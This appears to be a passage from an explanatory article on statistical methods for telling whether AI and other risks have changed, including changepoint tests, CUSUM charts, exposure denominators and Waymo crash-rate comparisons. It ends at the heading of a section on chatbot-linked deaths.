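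The result can depend on details of the method. Pisarenko and Sornette tested whether London is too large for the distribution of British city sizes. The p-value was above 0.10 when they compared the top gap with the next two, three or four gaps, and below 0.10 when they compared it with the next five or more. Moscow and St Petersburg counted as dragon kings on this test but not on a second test in the same paper.

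Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, argue that dragon kings are "a model dependent feature". They studied US insurance losses from catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. The three largest came from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center. Two of the three looked like outliers against a Pareto curve fitted to the whole dataset. When Janczura and Weron fitted only the upper tail, the index was about 1 and none of the three stood out.

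Sornette and his coauthors accept part of this criticism. Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples of 30 events that contained no outliers but had a somewhat heavier tail than the tests assumed. The tests then gave false alarms 30–50% of the time instead of 10%, and a check of the assumed tail would have missed the problem about half the time. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, call this "a very delicate and difficult field", partly because data are scarce. According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), researchers still dispute whether any earthquakes are dragon kings.

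Even a clear dragon king does not necessarily mean that the regime has shifted. The test is meant to detect whether the largest event came from a different mechanism, but that mechanism may have existed all along, such as a faulty component that the company's agents have always shared.

### Records and hindsight

If 100 companies run similar agents, and each has an independent 1% chance of a $400,000 loss in a given year, the chance that at least one of them suffers such a loss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A company that suffers this loss will find it very surprising given its own history, but people who read about it in the news shouldn't, because reporters would have covered it at any of the 100 companies.

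People often single out an event because it set a record. Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that if n years are comparable, each is equally likely to contain the most severe event, so the latest year holds the record with probability 1/n. This is true of any severity distribution, so the rule is useful when the tail is unknown. The latest of ten comparable years has a 10% chance of holding the record. On average, those ten years will include 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about three, record-setting years, counting the first.

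Years of AI use aren't comparable because use keeps growing. If the risk per use is constant, the chance that the record incident falls in the latest year equals that year's share of all exposure so far. With exposures of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 over five years, the fifth year's chance is 16/31, or 52%, and it approaches 50% if exposure keeps doubling. If exposure grows by a factor of a each year, the chance approaches (a − 1)/a. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025. If use grew that fast every year, about three years in four would set a record even with constant risk per use.

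A run of records can be more informative than one. The chance of records in the eighth, ninth and tenth years is 1/8 × 1/9 × 1/10, or 1 in 720, if exposure is constant, but about 1 in 8 if exposure doubles every year. Krug describes a similar comparison for the Olympic Games. The statistician Yang estimated that the population supplying the athletes grew by about 8% between Games. In the long run, that growth alone would produce a record in a given event at only about 7% of Games. Athletes set records far more often than that, so later researchers turned to models in which performance itself improves.

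People also watch many kinds of AI harm at once. With 20 separate kinds and ten comparable years of data on each, the chance that at least one kind sets its record this year is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

Including an extreme event in the data also changes the estimated risk. In December 2015, the River Lune in northern England reached the highest flow ever measured on a UK river. Using data up to 2014, Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn estimated in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) that the flood exceeded the level expected once in 1,000 years. When they added the flood to the data, the same method gave an estimate of about once in 200 years. An analyst using the first estimate might conclude that the river had changed, while one using the second might conclude that it had not.

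Both figures are probably biased. Leaving the flood out discards the best evidence about the tail, so it probably makes such floods look too rare. Including it makes them look too common, because the flood itself prompted the analysis. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, and an analyst waits until it first happens, in year N, then estimates its annual probability as 1/N. The estimate will average about 8%, four times the true value. Barlow and colleagues propose estimates that account for the event triggering the analysis, and *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) does the same for a rainfall disaster in Venezuela. Clauset and Woodard left out the 2001 attack, which probably made it look rarer than it was. That bias works against their conclusion that the attack was not an outlier.

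### How much one event should change the odds

Suppose an event has a 2% chance of occurring in a given year under the old regime and a 20% chance after a shift. If it occurs, the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses, is 20/2 = 10 in favor of a shift. An analyst who had given a shift a 10% probability beforehand would have started with odds of 1 to 9. The event multiplies those odds by ten, to 10 to 9, which raises the probability of a shift to 10/19, or about 53%.

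If the old probability was 10%, the Bayes factor is only 2. The odds become 2 to 9, and the probability of a shift is about 18%. An analyst who thinks 2% and 10% are equally likely should use their average, 6%, which raises the probability of a shift to about 27%. As long as the 10% figure has half the weight, the average can't fall below 5% and the Bayes factor can't exceed 4, however small the other estimate is. Uncertainty about the old probability therefore weakens the evidence a great deal, even if the best guess is that the event was almost impossible.

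Climate scientists compare the same kind of probabilities when they ask whether human activity made a flood or heatwave more likely. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) defines p₁ as the probability of the event in the actual climate, and p₀ as its probability in a world without human emissions and changes in land use. Climate models can simulate that second world, but AI researchers have no comparable way to simulate one in which AI risk stayed the same.

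The Bayes factor also depends on which shift the analyst is considering. With a tail index of 1, the company had about a 1% chance of a $400,000 loss in a normal year. A new model that errs twice as often would raise this to 2%, so the loss is weak evidence for such a change, and equally weak evidence that the agents handled twice as many invoices. If the company had removed the approval step, and the share of incidents above $100,000 had risen from 1% to 10%, the chance would be nearly 10%, so the loss is much stronger evidence for that kind of change. An analyst can always invent a shift after the fact that would have made the loss certain, but such a specific shift should have a low prior probability.

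The same applies to the choice of incident. If 10% was the probability of a shift in any one of 20 kinds of incident, divided equally among them, each kind has a prior probability of 0.5%. A Bayes factor of 10 then raises the probability for the kind that made the news to only about 5%.

The Bayes factor cannot exceed one divided by the event's probability under the old regime, even if a shift would have made the event certain. For Clauset and Woodard's estimate of 11–35%, the limit is between 3 and 9. Raising the probability of a shift from 10% to 95% requires a Bayes factor of 171, so the event's probability under the old regime would have to be below about 0.6%. A second event can provide more evidence than a better estimate of the first. In the original example, another such event the next year would raise the probability of a shift from 53% to 92%, while a year without one would lower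 it only to 48%.

### When one event is enough

A single event can be decisive if the old regime made that type of event nearly impossible. Suppose the company's payment system will not send money until a member of staff approves it, and an agent then pays a $50 invoice without approval. Suppose also that the safeguard would fail by accident only once in 1,000 years, but that such payments would occur in half of all years if someone had disabled it. The Bayes factor is then 500, which raises the probability that someone has disabled it from 10% to 98%. The $50 payment is far stronger evidence of a shift than the $400,000 loss, because the managers know how the approval step works and don't have to guess the shape of a loss distribution's tail.

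This conclusion depends on the log being accurate. If there is a 1% chance each year that a logging error makes an approved payment look unapproved, the Bayes factor falls to about 45 and the probability to 83%. Checking the payment records would be more useful than further statistical analysis. Doctors could draw a strong conclusion from a handful of cases in 1981, at the start of the AIDS epidemic, because they knew that the patients' type of pneumonia almost never occurred in healthy young men.

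A type of event that has never happened before may simply be rare. White (2013), in a third *Discussion* of the terrorism study, gives the example of US presidents. Someone forecasting in 1864 from past frequency alone would have predicted no assassinations, yet three presidents were assassinated between 1865 and 1901. By 2013, assassins had killed 4 of 44 presidents, or 9%. If every president had faced a 9% risk, there would still have been about a 24% chance that the first 15 all escaped. The first assassination was therefore weak evidence that the risk had changed.

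When an AI capability is new, there is sometimes good reason to think that a type of event was impossible before. Trout and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. If earlier models had failed at the same task in thorough tests, one verified success would show that a new kind of attack had become possible.

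A single extreme attack would be weak evidence of how often such attacks will happen. If events follow a Poisson distribution and one occurs in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the true average rate runs from about one every 40 years to about 5.6 a year.

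## Statistical tests for a change in frequency or severity

A series of counts reveals more about a rate than a single event can, and statisticians have several ways to test whether the rate has changed. Suppose a larger company's agents have long averaged four incidents a month. Workload and logging stay constant, so only chance or a change in the risk itself can move the count. Over two invented years, the company records these incidents:

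| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Year 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 7 |

The total rises from 48 to 72, or from an average of four a month to six. No single month stands out, since the highest count is eight.

### Comparing two periods

If the rate never changed, each of the 120 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year. The number in the second year should then behave like the number of heads in 120 coin tosses, and the chance of 72 or more heads is about 1.8%. When the two periods have different exposures, e₁ and e₂, the coin is biased: an incident falls in the second period with probability π = e₂/(e₁ + e₂). The probability that at least x₂ of n incidents fall there is

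p = Σ C(n, j) πʲ (1 − π)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from x₂ to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j incidents out of n.

The size of the change matters as much as the p-value. The estimated ratio of the two rates is 72/48, or 1.5. Its 95% interval is exp[ln 1.5 ± 1.96 √(1/48 + 1/72)], which runs from 1.04 to 2.16, so the true rate may have barely risen or may have doubled.

The test assumes that incidents are independent, that the rate is constant within each period, and that the analyst chose the periods before seeing the counts. The last assumption fails most often, because people usually compare periods after noticing a bad month.

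### False alarms from many comparisons

Suppose a company tracks ten categories of incident, each averaging four a month, and treats a monthly count of nine or more as an alarm. This might be a reasonable rule for one category in one month, because the probability of a count that high is about 2.1% if the rate hasn't changed. Over a year, however, the company checks 120 monthly counts, so it should expect two or three alarms even if nothing has changed, and the chance of at least one is over 90%.

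The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%, each monthly check must have a false-alarm probability below 0.05/120, or about 0.04%. That raises the threshold from nine incidents to 13, which makes the test less sensitive. A category whose rate had doubled to eight incidents a month would reach nine in 41% of months, but 13 in only 6%. An organisation that can easily investigate alarms may do better to limit the share of its alarms that are false, rather than try to prevent them all.

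Both remedies require knowing the number of comparisons. Readers of a public incident database can search for a change in any country, company or type of harm, and they rarely count the searches that found nothing.

### The CUSUM chart

A monthly threshold also wastes information. Six months of slightly high counts are more suspicious than one, but none of them may reach nine. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excesses. Each month, the analyst updates a running total:

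Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the month's count and k is a reference value. The running total, S, grows when counts exceed k, shrinks when they fall below it, and never drops below zero, so a year of low counts can't offset a later rise. The test signals a change when S reaches a chosen limit, h.

To detect a rise from λ₀ to λ₁, the best reference value is

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)

A count above this value is more probable at the higher rate, and a count below it is more probable at the lower one. For a rise from four to six, k is 2/ln 1.5, or about 4.9. Rounding it to 5 keeps the arithmetic in whole numbers. With h set at 7, the total never exceeds 2 in the first year. The second year goes as follows:

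| Month of year 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| CUSUM | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 13 |

The alarm comes in the sixth month, while the monthly threshold of nine never triggers one. The chart's last zero before the alarm gives a rough date for the change. Here that is the second month, so the estimate is two months late.

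With these settings, a company whose rate stayed at four incidents a month would get a false alarm about once every 108 months on average. If the rate rose to six, the test would take about seven months to detect the rise. An alarm triggered by ten or more incidents in a single month would have a similar false-alarm rate, one in 123 months, but would take 12 months on average to detect the same rise.

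The chart depends heavily on a correct baseline. If the true long-run rate had been five all along, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every year and a half. Public-health agencies, which have to estimate baselines that change with the seasons, use more complex variants of the CUSUM.

### Searching for an unknown date

The comparison of two years relied on a convenient boundary. A changepoint test considers every possible date. For each month τ, it compares how well two rates fit the data, one before the date and one after, with how well a single rate fits. If xₐ incidents occurred in the first τ months, x_b in the rest, and x in all T months, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

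LR(τ) = 2 [xₐ ln(xₐ/τ) + x_b ln(x_b/(T − τ)) − x ln(x/T)]

For a change at the end of the first year, LR is 4.8, which exceeds 3.84, the usual 5% limit for a date fixed in advance. LR peaks at 5.7 for a change two months later. But the highest of 23 candidates will often be large by chance, so an analyst who searches for the date has to raise the limit to roughly 8. A series with no change would produce a peak of 5.7 or more perhaps 15% of the time. The 24 counts therefore show a significant change only if the analyst chose the date in advance, knowing that the company had installed a new model at New Year.

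A Bayesian changepoint analysis gives each date a probability instead of picking the best one. Suppose the rate was certainly four before any change and six after it. A change after month τ then makes the data more probable than no change by a factor of

1.5^(x_b) × e^(−2(T − τ))

This factor is about 180 for a change at the end of the first year and 256 for a change two months later. Averaged over all 23 dates, it is about 52, which is the Bayes factor for a change at an unknown date. It would raise a 10% prior probability of a shift to 85%. If there was a change, it came after one of months 7 to 17 with 90% probability, so the data barely narrow down the date.

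Most of that Bayes factor comes from assuming a baseline of exactly four. Against a constant rate of five, a change from four to six has a Bayes factor of only about 3, which would raise the probability of a change from 10% to 26%. An analyst can't rule out a constant rate of five from these 24 months alone. That would take years of earlier records, which AI incident data usually lack.

### Several changepoints: PELT

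A longer series may change more than once, and extra changepoints always improve the fit, if only by following the noise. The standard solution is to charge for them. The analyst chooses the number of changepoints, m, and their dates to minimise

Σ C(segment) + βm

where C measures how badly a constant rate fits each segment (usually as minus twice the log-likelihood) and β is the penalty for each changepoint.

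A series of 24 months has over eight million possible divisions, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) introduced an algorithm called PELT, for Pruned Exact Linear Time. It works through the series month by month and finds the best division up to each month t from the best divisions up to earlier months:

F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + C(s + 1 to t) + β]

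PELT permanently discards any earlier month s that can no longer be the last changepoint in a best division, and it still finds the exact minimum. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) explains that the older approach solved the problem separately for one changepoint, two changepoints and so on, and that its computing time grew with the square of the series' length. PELT's computing time can grow only in proportion to the length if changes keep occurring as the series gets longer.

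A faster method doesn't help to choose the penalty β. In the company's series, adding one changepoint improves the fit by 5.7. The penalty for each added parameter is 2 under the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and ln 24, or about 3.2, under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). If the new rate is the only added parameter, the improvement exceeds the penalty under both criteria, which supports including the change. If the date also counts as a parameter, the BIC penalty is 6.4, which is too large for the change to be included.

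Heavy tails make changepoint tests less reliable. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, simulated 600 events from power-law distributions with a single change halfway through. One combination of standard settings, designed for normally distributed data, found at least 50 changepoints. A version of PELT that makes no assumption about the distribution did much better, but it often reported changes in data that had none. On such data, it correctly reported no change in only about 55% of trials with one penalty, and reported three or more changes in about 64% with another. Fagan and colleagues therefore place most confidence in changepoints detected under both penalties.

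### Hidden Markov models

PELT treats every segment as new. A hidden Markov model assumes instead that the process moves between a few recurring states, which nobody observes directly, like the states of the economy in Hamilton's unemployment model. Suppose the company has a calm state with four incidents a month and a busy state with six, and a 95% chance of staying in the same state from one month to the next. If p is last month's probability of the busy state, the probability before this month's count arrives is

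p′ = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

Observing x incidents then multiplies the odds of the busy state, p′/(1 − p′), by 1.5ˣ × e⁻², the probability of x incidents in the busy state divided by the probability of x incidents in the calm state.

The probability of the busy state starts at 50% and falls to 11% by the end of the first year. In the second year, it first passes 50% in the fifth month and reaches 85% in the sixth. It drops to 69% after the count of three in the tenth month and ends the year at 92%. Managers can use this running probability to decide each month how closely to supervise the agents.

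The example assumes the two rates and the switching probability are known. With real data, the analyst has to estimate them from the same short series, and a two-state model will return two states even if there is only one. The usual limiting distribution of the likelihood-ratio statistic can't be used to test the number of states, because the switching probabilities have no meaning when there is only one state. Researchers have applied both PELT and hidden Markov models to AI incidents, and their results depend on these choices.

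### When incidents cluster

Every calculation so far has assumed that incidents occur independently. When they cluster, the counts are overdispersed, meaning that their variance exceeds their mean. The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is

σ² = μ + μ²/θ

A smaller θ means more clustering. If the mean and θ are both 4, the variance is 8, twice the Poisson value, and the chance of nine or more incidents in a month rises from 2.1% to 7.3%. The company with ten categories should then expect about nine false alarms a year instead of two or three, and would need a threshold of 12 to bring the chance of a false alarm in each category back to roughly 2% a month. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two yearly rates widens from 1.04–2.16 to 0.89–2.51, so it now includes 1, the value for an unchanged rate.

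The negative binomial describes how widely counts vary but not why. The extra variation may come from mixing groups with different rates, or from contagion. A self-exciting process models contagion directly:

λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ)

In a self-exciting model, the incident rate is a background rate μ plus a temporary increase after each earlier incident. If each incident triggers r others on average, the long-run rate is μ/(1 − r). A company with two spontaneous incidents a month and an r of one half averages four incidents a month in total. If criminals start to copy successful attacks more readily and r rises to two thirds, the company averages six, even though it still has two spontaneous incidents a month. A Poisson test might detect the rise but would not show that contagion had caused it.

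The self-exciting model can produce the opposite error, indicating contagion where there is none, as it did in Mohler's simulations. It also requires the dates of individual incidents, which public databases often lack.

### How long detection takes

A test that finds no change is informative only if it would probably have detected a change had one occurred. Suppose a severe type of incident happens once every two years on average, and the rate doubles to once a year. If the old rate is known exactly, how many years of data does a one-sided 5% test need to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase?

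If the old rate is known, a doubling from one incident every two years to one a year takes about 18 years to detect. Over that period, the expected count is 9 incidents at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If 15 or more incidents are taken as evidence of a rise, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% and the chance of detecting the doubling is about 79%. If the old rate has to be estimated from a period of equal length, detection takes roughly 36 years of data on each side of the change. At higher rates detection is faster, and a doubling from four incidents a month to eight takes only about two months to detect when the old rate is known.

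This is the main reason to count frequent, minor incidents and near misses as well as disasters. But they help only if their rate rises and falls with the rate of severe incidents, and it would not if the company removed its approval step.

Changes in severity take a lot of data too. With 25 losses above the threshold and an estimated tail index of 1.2, the standard error is 1.2/√25, or 0.24. Suppose the next 25 large losses give an index of 0.8. The share of large losses that exceed ten times the threshold would then have risen from 6% to 16%. To test the difference, divide it by its standard error:

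z = (a₁ − a₂) / √(a₁²/n₁ + a₂²/n₂) = 0.4/0.29 = 1.4

That is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so an analyst could easily miss a change that made very large losses two and a half times as common.

### Did war decline after 1945?

The dispute over whether war has declined illustrates these choices with real data. Clauset fitted a single tail to the 51 interstate wars since 1823 with at least 7,061 battle deaths and found an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07, or a tail index of 0.53. Both the sizes of these wars and the gaps between the starts of all 95 wars in the data were consistent with an unchanging process. If that process continues, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) still uses the same fit.

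Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar view from 565 conflicts over 2,000 years. They estimated a shape parameter ξ of 1.5 (standard error 0.12), which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.67. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts follow a Poisson process at that rate, the chance of sixty years without one is e^(−60/93), or 52%, so the long gap since the last one is unremarkable. Scaling past deaths up to today's world population shortens the average gap to 35 years and cuts the chance to 18%. *Forecasting* (2020) endorses their argument and compares belief in a long peace to painting a target around bullet holes.

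Nils Lid Hjort, a statistician at the University of Oslo, analysed the same wars as Clauset but searched for a changepoint in the tail. The best candidate was 1965, during the Vietnam War. The tail index was 0.45 for the 37 large wars before that date and 0.93 for the 14 from then on. At those values, the share of large wars that kill more than a million people fell from about 11% to 1%. Hjort gives a p-value of 0.007 for the difference, but he calculated it as if 1965 had been chosen in advance, when he had used the data to select it. His general test for any change over time did not reject the hypothesis of no change, and a version tuned to find changepoints gave a p-value of 0.06.

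The later *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths rather than just the tail. Including the smaller wars lets the model detect a change even if the extremes remain uncertain. Hjort told Apollon, the university's research magazine, that the date of the change was uncertain but the difference between before and after was clear. Fagan and colleagues added civil and colonial wars and allowed any number of changes. They found changes around 1913 and 1946 in one dataset, on either side of the World Wars. When they divided deaths by world population, the candidate dates in the same data became 1883, 1912, 1952, 1956 and 1994.

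Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. In Clauset's data, 19 wars with at least 26,625 deaths began from 1823 to 1939, and five from 1940 to 2003. Comparing the two rates gives a one-sided p-value of about 10%. If the baseline is only the 27 years or so up to 1939, when ten such wars began, the p-value is about 0.3%. Fagan and colleagues report that Michael Spagat and Steven Pinker, who argue that war has declined, thought it wrong to deny a change without comparing the periods just before and after it. But the years just before 1940 stand out because they were so violent, which makes them a biased baseline for judging the years that followed.

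The two analyses also start from different default assumptions. Clauset requires strong evidence before rejecting a constant process, and acknowledges that the small number of large wars weakens any test. Hjort and colleagues look for the description that fits best, and find that two periods fit better than one. The two results are compatible, since Clauset rules out only a dramatic change. But the practical difference is large, because a given large war would be roughly 20 times less likely to reach the scale of the Second World War with Hjort's tail index for the later period than with Clauset's.

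### Were data breaches growing?

In the mid-2010s, security companies reported steep rises in data breaches. One report found 62% more breaches in 2013 than in 2012, and 493% more stolen records. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) examined 2,253 US breaches made public between 2005 and September 2015, and found no trend in either size or frequency. It used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to compare a model with a constant average to models in which the average could follow a curve over time. The constant model had the best BIC for both malicious breaches and negligent ones, such as lost laptops.

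Edwards and colleagues then used their trendless model to simulate 10,000 ten-year histories. The number of breaches rose by at least 62% in 14% of year-to-year comparisons. The 493% rise in stolen records had included one breach later found to be far smaller than first reported, and correcting it reduced the rise to 282%. Stolen records rose by at least that much in 18% of the simulated comparisons. The headline increases were therefore well within the range of chance. Overdispersion in the daily counts contributed to this, since a Poisson distribution fitted them very badly and a negative binomial fitted them well.

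*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, which used data up to September 2017, also found that the overall frequency of large breaches was flat. But separating breaches by cause showed that hacks by outsiders were becoming more common. Hacks that exposed more than 10,000 records grew by about 8% a year, and those that exposed more than a million grew by 19%. These estimates allowed for overdispersion. For the smaller threshold, the variance grew from 2 to 3.5 times the mean.

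Hacks also became more severe. The tail index fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. With an index of 0.65, about 5% of breaches above a given threshold are more than 100 times that threshold, and with 0.35 about 20% are. Each estimate used 50 hacks, so the standard errors are roughly 0.09 and 0.05, and the fall is nearly three times its standard error. The largest breach in the newer data exposed three billion records, compared with 130 million for the largest that Edwards and colleagues had seen.

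The two studies disagree mostly because they grouped the data differently. Edwards and colleagues counted hacking together with insider theft and payment-card fraud, and hacks made up only 60% of that malicious group. They also modelled breaches of every size, and the median malicious breach involved only about 3,000 records, so growth confined to very large hacks would hardly affect their model.

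Edwards and colleagues checked large breaches separately and again found no trend, but only 93 malicious breaches exceeded 500,000 records. Even without overdispersion, a sample this small gives a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points on the annual growth rate. A test at the 5% significance level would miss growth of 5% a year about two times in three, and the BIC, which is stricter, would miss it more often. They also warned that large breaches might recently have become more common in a way their data did not yet show.

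## Exposure and base rates

The workload in the two-year example was constant, but real AI use rarely is. Suppose the invoice company's agents cause four incidents one year and 12 the next, while the number of invoices grows from one million to five million. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 4 to 2.4 incidents per million invoices. At the old rate, the company should have expected 20 incidents, and the chance of 12 or fewer would have been about 4%. Someone who saw the incident log but not the number of invoices could easily mistake this improvement for a threefold rise in risk.

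### Choosing a denominator

The company could also divide its incidents by something other than invoices. The table uses the same 4 and 12 incidents throughout.

| Denominator | First year | Second year | Change in incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 200 | Up 50% |
| Dollars handled | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Up 20% |
| Hours of agent work | 20,000 | 60,000 | None |
| Invoices | 1 million | 5 million | Down 40% |

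All four results are correct, but each suits a different question. The average customer faced more incidents because each sent 2.5 times as many invoices. An insurer that charges by the dollar handled has reason to raise its price. To find out whether the agents have become more error-prone, an analyst should divide by invoices, or by hours if the chance of a mistake depends mainly on how long an agent works unsupervised. An analyst who picks the denominator after seeing all four results can report almost any conclusion, so it is best to choose it beforehand.

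Even a sensible denominator can mislead if the mix of work changes. Suppose simple invoices cause 2 incidents per million and complex ones cause 12. In the first year, the agents handled 800,000 simple invoices and 200,000 complex ones, causing 1.6 + 2.4 = 4 incidents. If all four million extra invoices in the second year were simple, that year's total is 9.6 + 2.4 = 12. The overall rate has fallen by 40%, although the agents are no better at either kind of invoice. To see this, the company would have to calculate a separate rate for each kind.

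### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars have the best exposure data of any AI system in wide use. Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, the cumulative total rose from 220.6 million to 271.3 million. Injury crashes rose from about 156 to 182, while the rate fell from 0.71 to 0.67 per million miles. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports the same pattern in Los Angeles, where crashes tripled as the fleet grew but the rate per mile fell.

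Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent comparison from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The IIHS is a research body funded by insurers.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
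| Any injury (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Serious enough to report to police (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any injury (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

These results depend on counting the same kinds of crashes for both groups. Until 2025, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes. If they had kept all 372, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, and its cars would have looked nearly twice as dangerous as human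 drivers instead of 68% safer. Their judgements were subjective, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.25 to 0.40, is far enough below 1 that many of the judgements could be wrong without reversing the result.

A mismatch of units can also double the apparent risk. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then collide, which is 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then hits someone else's car has one crash per 100 miles, because the other car's miles don't count towards the fleet's total. The robotaxi seems twice as bad, although each driver had one crash in 100 miles. A fair comparison uses crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. In 2022 the US figures were 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles.

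The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. For San Francisco, the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's comparison but 1.27 in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars mostly drive and adds an estimate of unreported crashes, while the IIHS study uses police reports from the whole urban area. Both still find Waymo's cars much safer there, by 90% and 76% respectively.

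Critics also object that about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. They note that the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures represent today's roads fairly but set a low standard for a machine. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, add that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision. Neither comparison covers freeways, and a low crash rate on city streets could not have revealed the problem Waymo had in freeway construction zones. In November 2026, California regulators called its cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in those zones, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

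The main weakness of Waymo's headline rate for detecting a regime shift is that it combines every mile since the service began. Phil Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo is not in the Vision Zero toolbox* (2026) that a big software change can bring new problems. If such a change had doubled the injury rate in the spring of 2026, the cumulative rate would have risen only from 0.71 to 0.84 per million miles. Waymo combines software versions because smaller samples do make the statistics weaker, but anyone can calculate a single quarter's rate by subtracting the previous cumulative total from the latest one. For that spring, this gives about 26 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.5 per million. The earlier rate would have produced about 36, and the chance of 26 or fewer at that rate is about 5%. The spring figures therefore show no sign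 of a rise and weak evidence of a fall.

### The rule of three

Zipper argued in January 2026, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that the question was open. The evidence on injuries is now strong, but he is still right about deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have about six over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars were half as likely to be in a fatal crash, a test at the 5% level would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo itself considers its mileage too low to judge its cars' safety on fatal crashes.

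When nobody has yet observed an event, there is a simple way to limit how common it could be. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if there are no events in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. A model that passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure could still fail up to 0.3% of the time. If people use it a million times a day in situations like those in the tests, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day.

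*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

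Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million miles, but Kalra and Paddock's limit applies only if there were no deaths, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. The blog Driverless Future argued that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and put the required distance at 291 million miles.

A more basic objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and a 10% chance that it equals the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability that it equals the human rate falls to about 4%. This takes much less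 driving than the 275 million miles required by the rule of three, but the result is only as reliable as the engineers' starting estimate. Both methods assume that the software stays the same.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

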